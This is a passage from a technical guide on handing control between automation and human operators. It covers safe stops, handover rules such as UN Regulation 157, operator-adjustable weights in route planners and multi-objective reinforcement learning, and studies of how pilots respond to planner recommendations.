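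**One option is to hand over early to a trained person.** On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas flight 32 broke apart soon after the Airbus A380 left Singapore, and the debris damaged systems across the aircraft. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes how the crew spent more than 90 minutes dealing with many alerts, some of which told them to repeat the same actions, while a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. Eventually the pilots set the alert instructions aside, asked what still worked, and landed safely. The alerting system had followed its logic correctly but could not judge the whole situation, whereas the crew could.

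Ben Morrison, a psychologist quoted in Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, points out that pilots may have several minutes to diagnose a problem, while a driver has seconds. Pilots also retrain when airlines add new automation, but car buyers don't have to.

Training does not guarantee that people will handle an emergency well. Mosier and colleagues also describe American Airlines flight 1400, which had an engine fire after leaving St Louis in 2007. The crew interrupted the emergency checklist several times for other tasks, which delayed cutting off fuel to the burning engine and contributed to further failures. Handing over early helps most when the automation keeps flying or driving while the person catches up, so that the aircraft or car is stable when she takes control.

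A **safe stop** works even if the person is asleep, whereas a handover might not, however long the warning. It also removes the deadline for taking over, so someone who needs four minutes to understand the situation can take them while the car is stationary.

The stop has to be safe where it happens, though, and a car standing in a motorway lane endangers everyone behind it. The manoeuvre also relies on automation that may have misunderstood the situation. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The software had classified the collision as a side impact, for which pulling over would have been reasonable. Pulling over and staying put are both forms of safe stop, and the automation may lack the information it needs to choose between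 them.

When automation lacks only one fact, it can ask a person for that fact and keep control. A full handover would give up everything the automation still does well. For example, a driverless car may be able to steer, brake and track pedestrians but not tell whether a flagman is waving it forward. A person can answer that question without having to regain the feel of the steering or take responsibility for the next bend.

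Asking a question works only if the automation can detect the gap and turn it into a question about something the person can see. A system that has mistaken a stop sign for a speed-limit sign won't ask about it, because it hasn't detected an error. A narrow question can also mislead, since a person can truthfully answer yes to "Is the lane clear of vehicles?" when a fire hose is lying across the lane.

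Letting the operator change the weights, while the planner does the rest of the work, suits faults that involve a judgement about priorities rather than a gap in knowledge. The dispatcher's planner could not have looked up whether a heart unit was worth twenty more minutes in the air, because that is a judgement about this passenger. Bradshaw and colleagues stress that only people answer for the consequences, and supporters of adjustable weights conclude that people should set the priorities.

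Adjusting weights may also improve the operator's awareness. The 2014 meta-analysis recommended keeping operators involved in choosing actions if recovery from failure is a serious concern, and adjusting weights is one way to do that. But the experiments compared amounts of automation and did not test adjustable weights, so this benefit is a guess. Adjustment has clearer drawbacks: the operator has to notice that the priorities are wrong and have time to change them, and the underlying planner has to be working properly.

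### What the rules require

For automated driving, regulators have already made part of this choice. Their rules generally follow the levels used by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2 the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3 the system drives, and a person has to be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system has to reach a safe stop by itself if it can't continue.

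The most specific rule on warning time is UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. Countries that have adopted it include EU members, the UK and Japan, but not the United States. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, it begins to stop, normally at least 10 seconds after the demand started. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It may begin stopping at once after a severe failure, and it must take emergency action itself if a collision is imminent.

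At 30 metres per second, stopping at that rate takes another 113 metres. If the car holds its speed during the warning, it needs about 410 metres for the whole sequence. For a foreseeable event, such as the end of the permitted road, the regulation requires the car to issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it.

Other driving rules are less exact:

- UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance, in which the driver stays responsible. It requires the system to monitor her engagement, warn her if it lapses, and bring the car to a controlled stop if she remains unresponsive.
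- EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles and requires them to reach a minimal risk condition, the legal term for a safe stop, when they can't continue.
- The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a transition demand to leave the person enough time to prepare, and requires the vehicle to cope if she fails to take over. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027.
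- California's Vehicle Code requires an autonomous vehicle to alert its operator to a failure, and to be capable of a complete stop if she does not take control. US federal safety standards set no minimum warning time.

The UN forum responsible for the two UN regulations scheduled a broader regulation on automated driving for adoption in June 2026. The 10-second figure comes from Regulation 157, so a manufacturer should check the broader regulation's status in each market before relying on that figure.

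Aviation rules are different because an airliner can't stop. Section 25.1329 of the US airworthiness standards, which has a close European counterpart, requires a timely visual and audible warning to each pilot after the autopilot disengages. The warning must be distinct from all other cockpit warnings. The rule also limits how sharply the aircraft may lurch when the autopilot disengages, but it sets no minimum notice beforehand.

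The autopilot of China Airlines 006 was still engaged as the aircraft rolled over, so a warning that followed disengagement would not have helped the captain. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on section 25.1329 now addresses that failure by recommending a "bark before bite" alert, which warns the crew, before the autopilot disengages, that it has been working near the limit of its authority. But the guidance is advisory, and an older aircraft may have no such alert.

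### Three questions

Within those rules, the designer can take each failure on her list through three questions:

1. Is there a safe stop?
2. Is there more time than the operator needs?
3. Does the fault lie in the priorities, in a missing fact, or in the sensors and actuators?

Actuators are the parts that move the machine, such as brakes and control surfaces.

She asks about the safe stop first because stopping can provide more time. For the second question, she counts the time from when the operator learns of the problem to the last moment when acting would still help. She compares this with the time a slow but realistic operator, rather than an average one, needs to notice, understand, decide and act.

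If the operator doesn't have enough time to respond, the automation has to act first. It stops if it can, and otherwise holds the steadiest state that its remaining equipment allows. Either may give the operator enough time to help. What she should do then depends on where the fault is. If the priorities are wrong, she changes the weights, and if a fact is missing, she supplies it. If a sensor or actuator is broken, she may have to take control or leave the machine stopped until someone repairs it.

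| | Medical diversion | Lost airspeed reading | Stopped driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a safe stop? | No | No | Yes, the car is already in it |
| Is there enough time? | Usually | Not at first | Yes, unless the car is in the way |
| Where is the fault? | Priorities | Sensors | A missing fact |
| Response | Change the weights | Hold steady, then hand over to a trained crew | Ask |

In the medical diversion, the aircraft can't stop, but the autopilot can fly it while the dispatcher works. With the nearest airport 15 minutes away, she probably has two minutes to raise the weight on medical care and check the new ranking, but she doesn't have ten.

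There is much less time to respond when the airspeed reading is lost. On Air France 447, the lasting stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Asking the pilots for the speed would not have helped, because they had no reliable figure to give. Changing the weights would not have helped either, because no choice of priorities can restore a blocked probe.

Pilots can fly safely for a while without an airspeed reading by holding a known nose angle and engine power, which usually gives the ice time to clear. If the automation held those settings and clearly showed which readings it had rejected, the crew would have time to find the procedure. Engineers can also extend the automation to estimate airspeed from other measurements, including the angle of the wing to the air, as Boeing's 787 can. Someone still has to be ready to fly if that estimate fails too.

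The driverless car has stopped in front of a flagman because it can't interpret his gesture. Unless it is on a railway crossing or blocking an ambulance, it can wait while a remote assistant looks through its cameras and tells it that the flagman is waving it through. If it had stopped because a camera had failed, the assistant couldn't fix the fault by answering a question, and the car should stay where it is until someone collects it.

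Adjustable weights might also get the car moving. If the assistant raised the weight on progress and lowered the one on caution, the planner would eventually choose to drive on rather than wait. But it still couldn't interpret the flagman's signal, and it would apply the lower weight on caution to the workers behind him as well.

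## Building a weighting that operators can change

A dispatcher who raises the weight on medical care relies on the planner to produce a sensible new ranking. Whether the ranking is sensible depends on how the designer chose, scaled and combined the factors, and on which limits apply regardless of the weights.

The simplest objective function is a weighted sum:

S = Σ w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

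Each x is an airport's score on one factor, scaled so that 0 is the worst value the designer expects and 1 is the best. Each w is the weight on that factor. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so S also falls between 0 and 1. The airport with the highest S ranks first.

The following example is invented. It reuses the letters A, B and C for three new airports, which all have the same weather.

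| Airport | Flying time | Time score | Medical care score | Weather score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 minutes | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| B | 30 minutes | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| C | 23 minutes | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.7 |

The time score falls evenly from 1 for a 10-minute flight to 0 for a 60-minute flight. Suppose the dispatcher gives time a weight of 0.3, medical care 0.5 and weather 0.2:

- A: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.61
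- B: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.77
- C: 0.3 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.68

B ranks first. If she moves weight from medical care to time and leaves weather at 0.2, B stays first until the weight on time reaches 0.5, where A and B tie at 0.71. Above 0.5, the planner recommends A.

### Factors and scales

A factor belongs in the sum if the operator would accept a worse score on it to get a better score on another. Flying time and medical care meet this condition. Runway length mostly doesn't, because once the runway is long enough, another 500 metres won't make up for a worse hospital.

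The designer also has to decide what to measure. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, NASA's diversion planner ranked Cheyenne above Denver in a medical emergency, although Denver was closer, because Cheyenne had a trauma centre 3 nautical miles from the airport and Denver's was farther away. That ranking suits a badly injured passenger, but the distance to a trauma centre is a poor guide to whether the hospital has a heart unit. If the passenger has had a heart attack, raising the medical weight makes the planner favour airports near trauma centres more strongly.

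The effect of a weight depends on the scale of its factor. In the invented example, the time scale covers 50 minutes, so at a weight of 0.3 each extra minute lowers an airport's score by 0.006 points. At a weight of 0.5, an improvement of 0.1 in medical care adds 0.05 points, which offsets about eight more minutes in the air. If another designer runs the time scale from 10 to 35 minutes, each minute subtracts twice as much and the same improvement offsets only about four, although the dispatcher still sees weights of 0.3 and 0.5.

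The choice of scale can change which option ranks first. With weights of 0.4 on time, 0.4 on medical care and 0.2 on weather, B beats A by 0.74 to 0.66 on the original scale. On the shorter scale, A's time score becomes 0.8 and B's becomes 0.2, and A wins by 0.62 to 0.58.

Some planners rescale every factor for each request, giving the best available option 1 and the worst 0. The effect of each weight then depends on which options are on the list. With weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, such a planner ranks A first. If airport D is added, 55 minutes away and with the same medical and weather scores as A, B moves into first place. Nobody would choose D over A, but D stretches the time scale and so shrinks the gap between A's and B's time scores. Fixed scales avoid this problem if the designer has chosen a realistic range.

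Unknown ranges also make it hard to give one factor strict priority. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) describes a delivery robot that should keep off lawns unless staying off would mean crossing a kerb it can't climb. A weighted sum trades grass against the kerb at a "finite exchange rate", so the robot will try the kerb if the alternative is crossing enough grass. A very large weight on the kerb prevents this only if the designer knows how much grass a route might include, because a weight that works for a short delivery may fail on a long one.

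Correlated factors cause a different problem, because they count the same concern more than once. NASA's planner evaluates both distance and fuel, which usually rise together. Suppose the designer of the invented planner adds a fuel score that equals the time score at every airport. The dispatcher gives time, fuel and medical care 0.4 each and weather 0.2, and the planner divides by 1.4 so that the weights add up to 1. Before the change, equal weights on time and medical care put B first. Now A, the nearer airport, gets credit for both time and fuel and wins by 0.73 to 0.70, although the dispatcher still thinks she is treating time and medical care equally.

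Deleting one of the correlated factors is sometimes a mistake, because each may measure a separate effect. A longer flight, for example, may both harm the patient and cost the airline money. The designer should ask why each factor is included. If fuel is there only to ensure that the aircraft lands with enough left, a minimum-fuel constraint can replace the fuel score.

### An airport that no weights can choose

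Airport C never ranks first, whatever weights the dispatcher enters, even though it is a reasonable compromise. It is seven minutes closer than B and has much better medical care than A, and neither A nor B beats it on every factor.

Averaging A and B shows why. If seven of 15 identical diversions went to A and eight to B, their average time score would be 0.74, the same as C's, and their average medical score would be 0.67, higher than C's 0.64. The weather scores are equal. So for any set of weights, the average total is at least as high as C's total. An average can't exceed the better of the two airports in it, so either A or B must score at least as well as C. C can at best tie, if the dispatcher puts all the weight on weather.

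A dispatcher might well want C. Her passenger may not be able to wait 30 minutes but may need more than a small emergency department. She can get C by setting limits:

- A time score of at least 0.7, which means no more than 25 minutes in the air. This excludes B.
- A medical care score of at least 0.6. This excludes A.

Only airport C is left. A minimum is better set as a constraint than as a weight, because weights are suited to trade-offs. The designer could also score each airport by its worst factor, which would put C first with 0.64, but that score would leave out how well an airport does on its other factors.

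Limits have their own weakness, because they remove even options that narrowly miss them. If the dispatcher required a time score of at least 0.75, or 22.5 minutes, C would miss the limit by half a minute and she would have no airports left. The planner should then show her which limit removed each airport and how far the airport missed it, so that she can relax one.

Neither tool can supply a missing fact. If the dispatcher learns that ambulance crews at B are on strike, and the planner has no factor for ambulances, she needs a way to exclude B or correct its medical score by hand.

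Excluding B is quicker, and with the original weights C then leads A by 0.68 to 0.61. Correcting B's score keeps more of the planner's work. If she lowers B's medical care from 0.9 to 0.4, B drops to 0.52 and comes last for this passenger, but it remains available to a flight with a hydraulic fault and nobody ill. Either way, the planner should record the reason and an expiry time that she enters, or B may stay excluded or marked down after the strike ends.

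### Switches, ranks, sliders and limits

Designers can give the operator several kinds of control over priorities, and the choice affects the answer. Suppose the dispatcher's view is that time matters most and medical care comes next. This is what the invented planner would recommend if she entered that view in different ways:

| Control | What the planner receives | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| On/off switches | Time and medical care on, weather off | B |
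| Ranks, first formula | Weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 | B |
| Ranks, second formula | Weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 | A |
| Sliders | Weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 | A |
| Limit | At most 25 minutes, then the best medical care | C |

**On/off switches** are fast and hard to misread. Clare and colleagues chose them for their unmanned-vehicle scheduler because people estimating a number tend to start from the one they see and adjust it too little. A dispatcher who sees 0.3 for time might raise it to 0.4 when her priorities call for 0.6. In their scheduler, a factor that was on had a weight of 1 and most factors that were off had a weight of 0.05, so those factors could still decide between options that were otherwise nearly equal. But switches can't express a moderate preference. If time and medical care are both on, they count equally, even though the dispatcher wanted to weight them differently.

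**Ranks** let her put time above medical care without choosing numbers, but the designer then has to choose the numbers for her. The table gives two common formulas for doing this. The first gives three factors weights in the ratio 3:2:1, and the second, the rank-order centroid, averages all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. The two formulas lead to different airports for the same passenger. Clare and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which operators ranked the criteria for allocating resources. The operators needed significantly fewer steps than with a more manual method, but their results were not significantly better.

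A planner can also treat a ranking as a strict order. Jia and How filter the options by the most important cost, keep those within a set tolerance of the best, and then filter the remaining options by the next cost. If the dispatcher puts time first with a tolerance of 10 minutes, A and C remain, and the planner picks C because it is better on medical care. In a benchmark of 60 simulated deliveries, their full method, which also adjusts each route before filtering, followed the user's preferences substantially better than tuned weighted sums did. Where the costs stayed on a similar scale from one task to the next, a well-tuned weight worked equally well.

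**Sliders** offer the most precision, but many small adjustments have no effect on the result. In the invented example, raising the weight on time from 0.30 doesn't change the choice of airport until the weight passes 0.50, when A overtakes B. That threshold depends on how the planner lowers the other weights to keep the total at 1. It is 0.50 if the planner lowers medical care alone, but about 0.54 if it lowers medical care and weather in proportion. The dispatcher may not notice which rule the designer chose.

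Adjustable limits use familiar units. A dispatcher understands a limit of 25 minutes but may have no idea what a weight of 0.3 means. For an operator in a hurry, a preset for the type of emergency plus one or two limits is probably the easiest combination to get right, though this is a design judgement, not an experimental result. Sliders are more useful before a mission, when the operator has time to compare several plans.

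### Limits that the weights cannot override

Some limits, such as minimum runway length, have to hold even if the operator sets the weights badly, so the designer should keep them out of the weighted sum and check them separately.

This leaves the question of who may change each limit:

| Limit in a diversion | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| The aircraft has enough fuel to reach the airport | Nobody, though the crew can correct a wrong fuel reading |
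| Required fuel reserve and runway margin | The captain, by a separate emergency decision |
| Longest acceptable flight and lowest acceptable medical rating | The dispatcher, as part of normal planning |

The middle row is needed because keeping a safety margin can be the wrong choice in an emergency. The captain of a burning aircraft may sensibly pick the nearest runway even if it is a little short, and US rules let a captain deviate from the rules as far as an emergency requires. But the captain should have to override the margin deliberately, and only for that flight. When a dispatcher raises the weight on medical care, the fuel reserve should not shrink as a side effect.

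Irreversible actions need their own permission. In Clare and colleagues' scheduler, when the operator switched off the objective of destroying hostile targets, its weight became 0 instead of 0.05. A weight of 0.05 could have let the planner schedule an attack that the operator had not allowed. The operator also had to approve each launch.

The US Air Force's STARS programme puts the protected limits in a separate component. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes using a neural network to control satellites that inspect other spacecraft. In one of the programme's studies, an operator could choose the relative weights of goals such as saving fuel and completing the inspection. A checker between the network and the thrusters tests each action against 14 constraints on motion, power, temperature and nearby objects, and modifies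 only the unsafe ones.

STARS also lets the operator set safety limits in the checker. This is useful if the mission changes, but it also lets her weaken the protection meant to catch her mistakes. A safer arrangement would let her tighten a limit freely but require a second person to loosen it. Hobbs and colleagues left tests with operators to future work, so how people would use this control is unknown.

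A checker can also hide a poor controller. Hobbs and colleagues found that if training did not penalise a network for triggering the checker, the network came to depend on it in risky situations and did not learn to behave safely by itself. The autopilot of China Airlines 006 hid a problem in a similar way, by holding the wings level until it ran out of control authority. The designer should record how often the checker intervenes and treat a rising rate as a warning.

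### Learned systems that accept weights

An operator can't usefully adjust a neural network's internal numbers, but researchers have found a way to add a few named weights to one.

The method builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for each. From these rewards it learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Designers normally combine the rewards for speed, energy and safety into one number with fixed weights. The trade-off set by those weights is then built into the policy, so changing it requires training again.

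In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each objective keeps its own reward. The policy receives the weights on these rewards as an input alongside the sensor readings. The training program varies the weights from run to run, so the policy learns to act under many different priorities. After training, the operator supplies the weights, and the policy's parameters stay fixed.

In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) trained a policy of this kind to drive a simulated 44-tonne truck along 3 kilometres of three-lane motorway. The policy could change lanes, adjust the truck's speed by 1 metre per second, or change its distance from the vehicle in front. Its three objectives were driver cost, energy cost and safety, and the safety objective combined a penalty for collisions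 with a reward for arriving.

They expressed driver time, electricity and collisions in money, which removes the arbitrary scales. A driver costs €50 an hour and electricity €0.50 per kilowatt-hour. Someone still has to choose a price for a collision, and they used €1,000, the owner's share of an insurance claim. That figure leaves out harm to anyone else, which is a good reason not to rely on the weighted sum for safety.

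The team tested 500 sets of weights in each of three traffic conditions, with five runs for each set. These are four of the resulting behaviours in medium traffic, each the average of its five runs:

| Behaviour | Average speed | Energy cost | Driver cost | Distance covered | Runs that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest energy cost | 1.4 m/s | €0.12 | €2.78 | 371 m | 0 of 5 |
| An intermediate setting | 13.5 m/s | €1.24 | €2.41 | 2,207 m | 3 of 5 |
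| Lowest energy cost that always arrived | 19.4 m/s | €1.78 | €2.15 | 3,168 m | 5 of 5 |
| Lowest driver cost | 22.1 m/s | €2.16 | €1.85 | 3,120 m | 5 of 5 |

The last two rows show the weights working as intended. Going faster raised the energy cost by about a fifth and cut the driver cost by about a seventh, without retraining.

In the first row, an extreme priority led the truck to save energy by driving at walking pace until time ran out. Its total cost was €2.90, lower than that of any behaviour that always arrived, because it covered only an eighth of the distance. The reward for arriving is part of the safety objective, so an operator who lowers the weight on safety also reduces the reward for finishing the journey. A minimum speed or a deadline, set as a constraint, would be a better safeguard than a warning to choose the weights carefully.

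A rule-based filter prevented the truck from changing lanes without a large enough gap, whatever the weights were. When Pathare and colleagues removed it, they found fewer collision-free behaviours. Their published trade-offs include only behaviours that had no collision in five runs, so the results don't show how many of the 500 settings led to crashes. Five runs without a collision are also weak evidence of safety, since a truck that crashed in 45% of runs would have about a 5% chance of completing five without a crash.

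The airport C problem also applies to the policy. The policy learns to maximise a weighted sum, so training does not steer it towards a compromise that no set of weights would rank first.

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) let the user weight aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency. The user could not change the core reward for avoiding collisions, staying in lane and making progress. In a simulated city, more weight on speed made the car significantly faster, and more weight on comfort made its movements smoother. But across 540 sets of weights, the car completed only 57% of its route on average, and the simulation ignored traffic lights.

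The fixed core reward provides weaker protection than the truck's filter because it encourages the policy to avoid collisions during training but can't block a dangerous action on the road. A designer who needs a guarantee has to add a filter or checker that acts while the system is running.

The most direct evidence from a real machine is *PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026), which trained a policy for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The operator sets how much weight the policy gives to following commands, staying stable and saving energy. Requirements such as posture and the timing of each foot's contact with the ground stay fixed, because they keep the robot walking and an operator has no reason to trade them off. In demanding simulated tests, the robot fell in 6% of runs with this design and in up to 21.8% with alternative designs.

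On the real robot, changing only the weights cut energy use by up to 30.4% and position error by up to 38.7% compared with balanced weights. These are the best results for each goal, which the robot did not achieve together, and they come from five trials per condition. In simulation, the team tried 100 sets of weights. For 33 of them, another set did at least as well on all three goals and better on at least one. An operator who picked one of those 33 would have done worse on at least one goal without doing better on any other, though the loss may have been small.

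### Weights and situations outside training

With a written formula, the designer can work out the result of any weights, but a learned policy may behave unpredictably if the operator enters weights unlike those used in training. This risk is greater when developers train the policy on recorded data, because the recordings may cover only a narrow range of priorities. *MODULI* (2024) reports that existing methods of this kind generalise poorly to weights outside that range and produce behaviour that doesn't match what the user asked for.

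A wrong preference can be dangerous as well as inconvenient. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, discusses a humanoid robot whose user weights obeying movement commands against yielding to physical contact, which affects how hard the robot pushes. During training, the robot's policy also received a force limit of between 5 and 15 newtons as a separate input. A designer should restrict the controls to the range she has trained and tested, and tell the operator when a request falls outside it.

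Most of these studies did not test changing the weights during use. Mousa and colleagues kept the weights fixed throughout each run, in training and in every reported evaluation. Surmann and colleagues also drew one set of weights per training run. Neither result shows what happens if an operator changes priorities while the robot is mid-stride or the car is halfway round a bend.

In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second program chooses the weights for a robot that carries loose loads. It updates them less often than the robot moves its legs, and learns to avoid abrupt changes unless conditions are changing quickly. A human operator's new setting could also take effect gradually, over a second or two. That would be too slow in an emergency that requires an immediate change, so the designer has to test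 how fast the weights can change before the machine becomes unstable.

Unfamiliar situations are harder to handle than unfamiliar weights. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight algorithms on six types of simulated task, varying conditions such as friction and the layout of a maze. They scored each algorithm by comparing the range of trade-offs it achieved with the best known range, with 1 as a perfect score. The best algorithm scored 0.66 on a simple lunar landing task and 0.07 on the video game Super Mario Bros. Scores were negligible on a stage of the game that they had left out of training.

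The same study also supports adjustable weights. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward. On normal ground, the best results came from a high weight on speed, which made the robot lean forward. On a slippery floor, giving more weight to keeping the body upright worked best. A policy trained with one fixed weighting learned a single way of hopping and failed in the hardest conditions. Teoh and colleagues found the best weights by trying many and comparing the results afterwards, but an operator would have to choose them before the robot fell.

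## Designing the exchange between operator and automation

An operator of the hopping robot would have had almost no time to change the weights, but a dispatcher usually has a few minutes. How the designer structures that time can change which plan the dispatcher chooses, even with the same planner and data.

### A diversion from first alert to new route

NASA's diversion planner, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, runs at a ground station where one operator follows up to 30 aircraft. A medical emergency illustrates the exchange between operator and planner, which Brandt and colleagues describe in full.

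The exchange starts with a radio call from the pilot or an alert in the list of flights. Red alerts need action at once, amber ones can wait, and green ones are for information. The alert also shows whether the operator has to act or somebody else, such as the pilot, is responsible, so she does not spend time on other people's problems while following 30 flights.

If the aircraft has to divert, she picks one of the station's 13 plays. The "Medical Emergency" play opens a checklist with her tasks in white and the automation's in blue, and it starts the planner with a stored set of weights. Sliders show her these weights, which are highest for the time needed to reach each airport and its distance from medical facilities.

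The planner returns a ranked list of airports and selects the top one. A table below the sliders shows the values behind the ranking. The operator sees on a map the suggested route in grey and a window with the airport's weather report, its runway details, a rating of the path and a few reasons. She can also ask for a rating of an airport the planner did not recommend.

Suppose the planner has ranked Cheyenne above Denver, which is nearer, as in the earlier example, but the passenger gets worse and the operator decides that landing soon matters more than a short ambulance ride. She moves the sliders and runs the query again. If she has given time enough weight, Denver now ranks first.

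The aircraft's flight has not changed up to this point. Once the operator and the pilot agree on an airport, the operator sends the route to the cockpit by data link, and the pilot asks air traffic control for approval. A bad ranking can therefore affect the flight only if the operator, pilot and controller all accept the route, and each of them may have information that the planner lacks. Afterwards, the operator decides whether to keep following the flight closely or lower its priority.

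The prototype also had faults that another team could easily repeat. In their slides on the study, Brandt and colleagues report that participants did not always understand the goal of a play. "Medical Emergency" could mean landing as quickly as possible or getting to the best hospital, which can require different airports. Participants liked the spoken announcements but thought there were too many, and some played while the operator or pilot was speaking. Voice commands worked for only some participants.

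The team also noted that airlines hate diversions and that the station did not yet help anyone avoid one. The weights have the same limit, because they only change how the planner ranks diversion airports, and an operator who asks for that ranking has already accepted that the aircraft will divert.

### Miles and words instead of scores

Pilots found the planner's numeric scores misleading, so NASA changed the display to quantities such as nautical miles and to categories in plain English. An operator can't check a medical score of 0.6 against anything she knows, but if the display shows a trauma centre 3 miles from the airport, she can compare that with a map or ring the hospital.

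Percentages can mislead too. One version of the planner showed pilots their chance of completing the approach and landing, such as 55%. The figure referred to the first attempt, and a pilot who failed would normally climb away and try again. Someone who didn't know this might think 55% meant a 45% chance of a crash.

However, plain words hide detail. If a designer labels medical care "good" within 5 miles and "fair" beyond that, a hospital 4.9 miles away gets the same label as one half a mile away, but a different label from one 5.1 miles away. Showing the distance and the word together is safer.

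Even familiar figures such as flying time need a definition. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested a diversion aid with 32 professional pilots, and 17 of them wondered what the system took into account. They asked, for example, whether the flying time included the approach and whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only four asked how the system weighted its criteria. A dispatcher who raises the weight on flying time needs to know whether it includes the approach, because a long approach could use up the minutes she is trying to save.

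### How visible reasoning changed pilots' behaviour

An operator who can see the planner's reasons should be better able to judge when to trust it. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, with 12 airline pilots acting as ground operators. In each of six scenarios, a pilot had to find landing sites for six aircraft under time pressure, and the planner recommended a runway for each aircraft.

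In some scenarios the pilots saw the recommendation with basic facts about the runway. In others they also saw the chance of landing on the first attempt, and in the rest they saw that chance and the reasons for it. The best option had at least an 80% chance of success for half of the aircraft, but only 40% to 65% for the other half.

The pilots' trust, measured by questionnaire, rose as the display showed more, and was highest when it showed the reasons for the recommendation. They also looked up the weather report or approach charts behind the recommendation less often, dropping from more than 60% of the time when they saw only the recommendation to 28% to 44% with either fuller display.

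Whether they looked into other airports depended on the risk as well:

| Best available option | Recommendation alone | With chance of success | With chance and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High risk | 73% | 76% | 78% |

Pilots who saw a high percentage chance of a successful landing often accepted the planner's choice of airport and moved on to the next aircraft. When the percentage was low, they seem to have believed it but doubted that the planner had found the best airport. Showing reasons as well as the percentage made almost no further difference to this behaviour.

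Transparency also did not significantly increase the pilots' agreement with the planner in Sadler and colleagues' own statistical test, although the paper's abstract lists greater agreement among the effects of transparency. The pilots took the recommended runway between 73% and 95% of the time, depending on the condition, and agreed with the planner less often when the risk was high.

The bigger limitation is that the planner always recommended the option it calculated to be best. Pilots who checked less therefore lost little, and the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed a bad recommendation. The reasons shown also covered only the route, approach and landing. For the passenger with a heart attack, such a display could show a 95% chance of landing at airport A and list accurate reasons without mentioning heart units.

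The percentage and the reasons help an operator check how the planner handled the factors it includes. To help her notice a missing factor, the designer would have to list the main ones the planner leaves out. Sadler and colleagues' pilots also wanted fewer menus between them and the weather reports and charts, which is sensible because people under time pressure are more likely to check something they can already see.

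### The effect of an early suggestion

A good explanation may still come too late if the operator has already started to think along the planner's lines. The most detailed evidence on this point comes from the 1994 experiment by Layton and colleagues, which included the flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Thirty pilots from eight major airlines took part, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each used one of three designs, with ten pilots per design:

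- **Sketching:** the pilot drew the route, and the computer filled in the details.
- **Sketching and limits:** the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and have the computer find a route.
- **Automatic suggestion:** the pilot had both of those tools, but the computer also displayed a route of its own as soon as it detected a problem. By default, this route avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation.

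Two of the designs already let the pilot adjust constraints. The sessions lasted three hours, about half of which was training. All the pilots then worked through the same four cases in the same order.

In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went north around it. Of the 20 who could ask for or receive a computer-generated route, 18 took the computer's fuel-efficient one, which passed close to the forecast storm. Only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose that path, and six stayed farther north.

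Layton and colleagues traced this difference to the sketchers having to build the route one leg at a time. This led them to zoom in on the place where they could turn towards their destination. They saw how close the turn would bring them to the storm and began to wonder whether the forecast was right. Most of the others saw a finished route on a national map and thought it looked fine.

Both routes were reasonable in that case. In the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, sketching was a disadvantage. Four of the ten sketchers went south of a storm into headwinds, and their routes took about eight minutes longer than the northern one and used about 3% more fuel. Three sketchers had not looked at the wind map. All ten pilots with the automatic suggestion went north.

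In the third case, the Cheyenne flight, the computer produced a poor eastern route between two storm cells because it relied on the forecast. Pilots in the automatic group saw this route at once, but they could get the better western route by sketching it or relaxing the limits.

| Design | Worked out routes on more than one side of the storms | Chose the poor eastern route |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
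| Sketching and limits | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The middle column of the table shows that the automatic group compared alternatives more than any other group, which suggests that the four pilots who followed the computer did not do so blindly. Several pilots in the group produced the western route and saw on the turbulence display that it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They rejected it for that reason, saw no other alternative, and went back to the computer's suggestion. They showed no sign of considering that the storms beside the eastern route might not follow the forecast. One pilot who flew the eastern route said afterwards that he would have preferred the western one.

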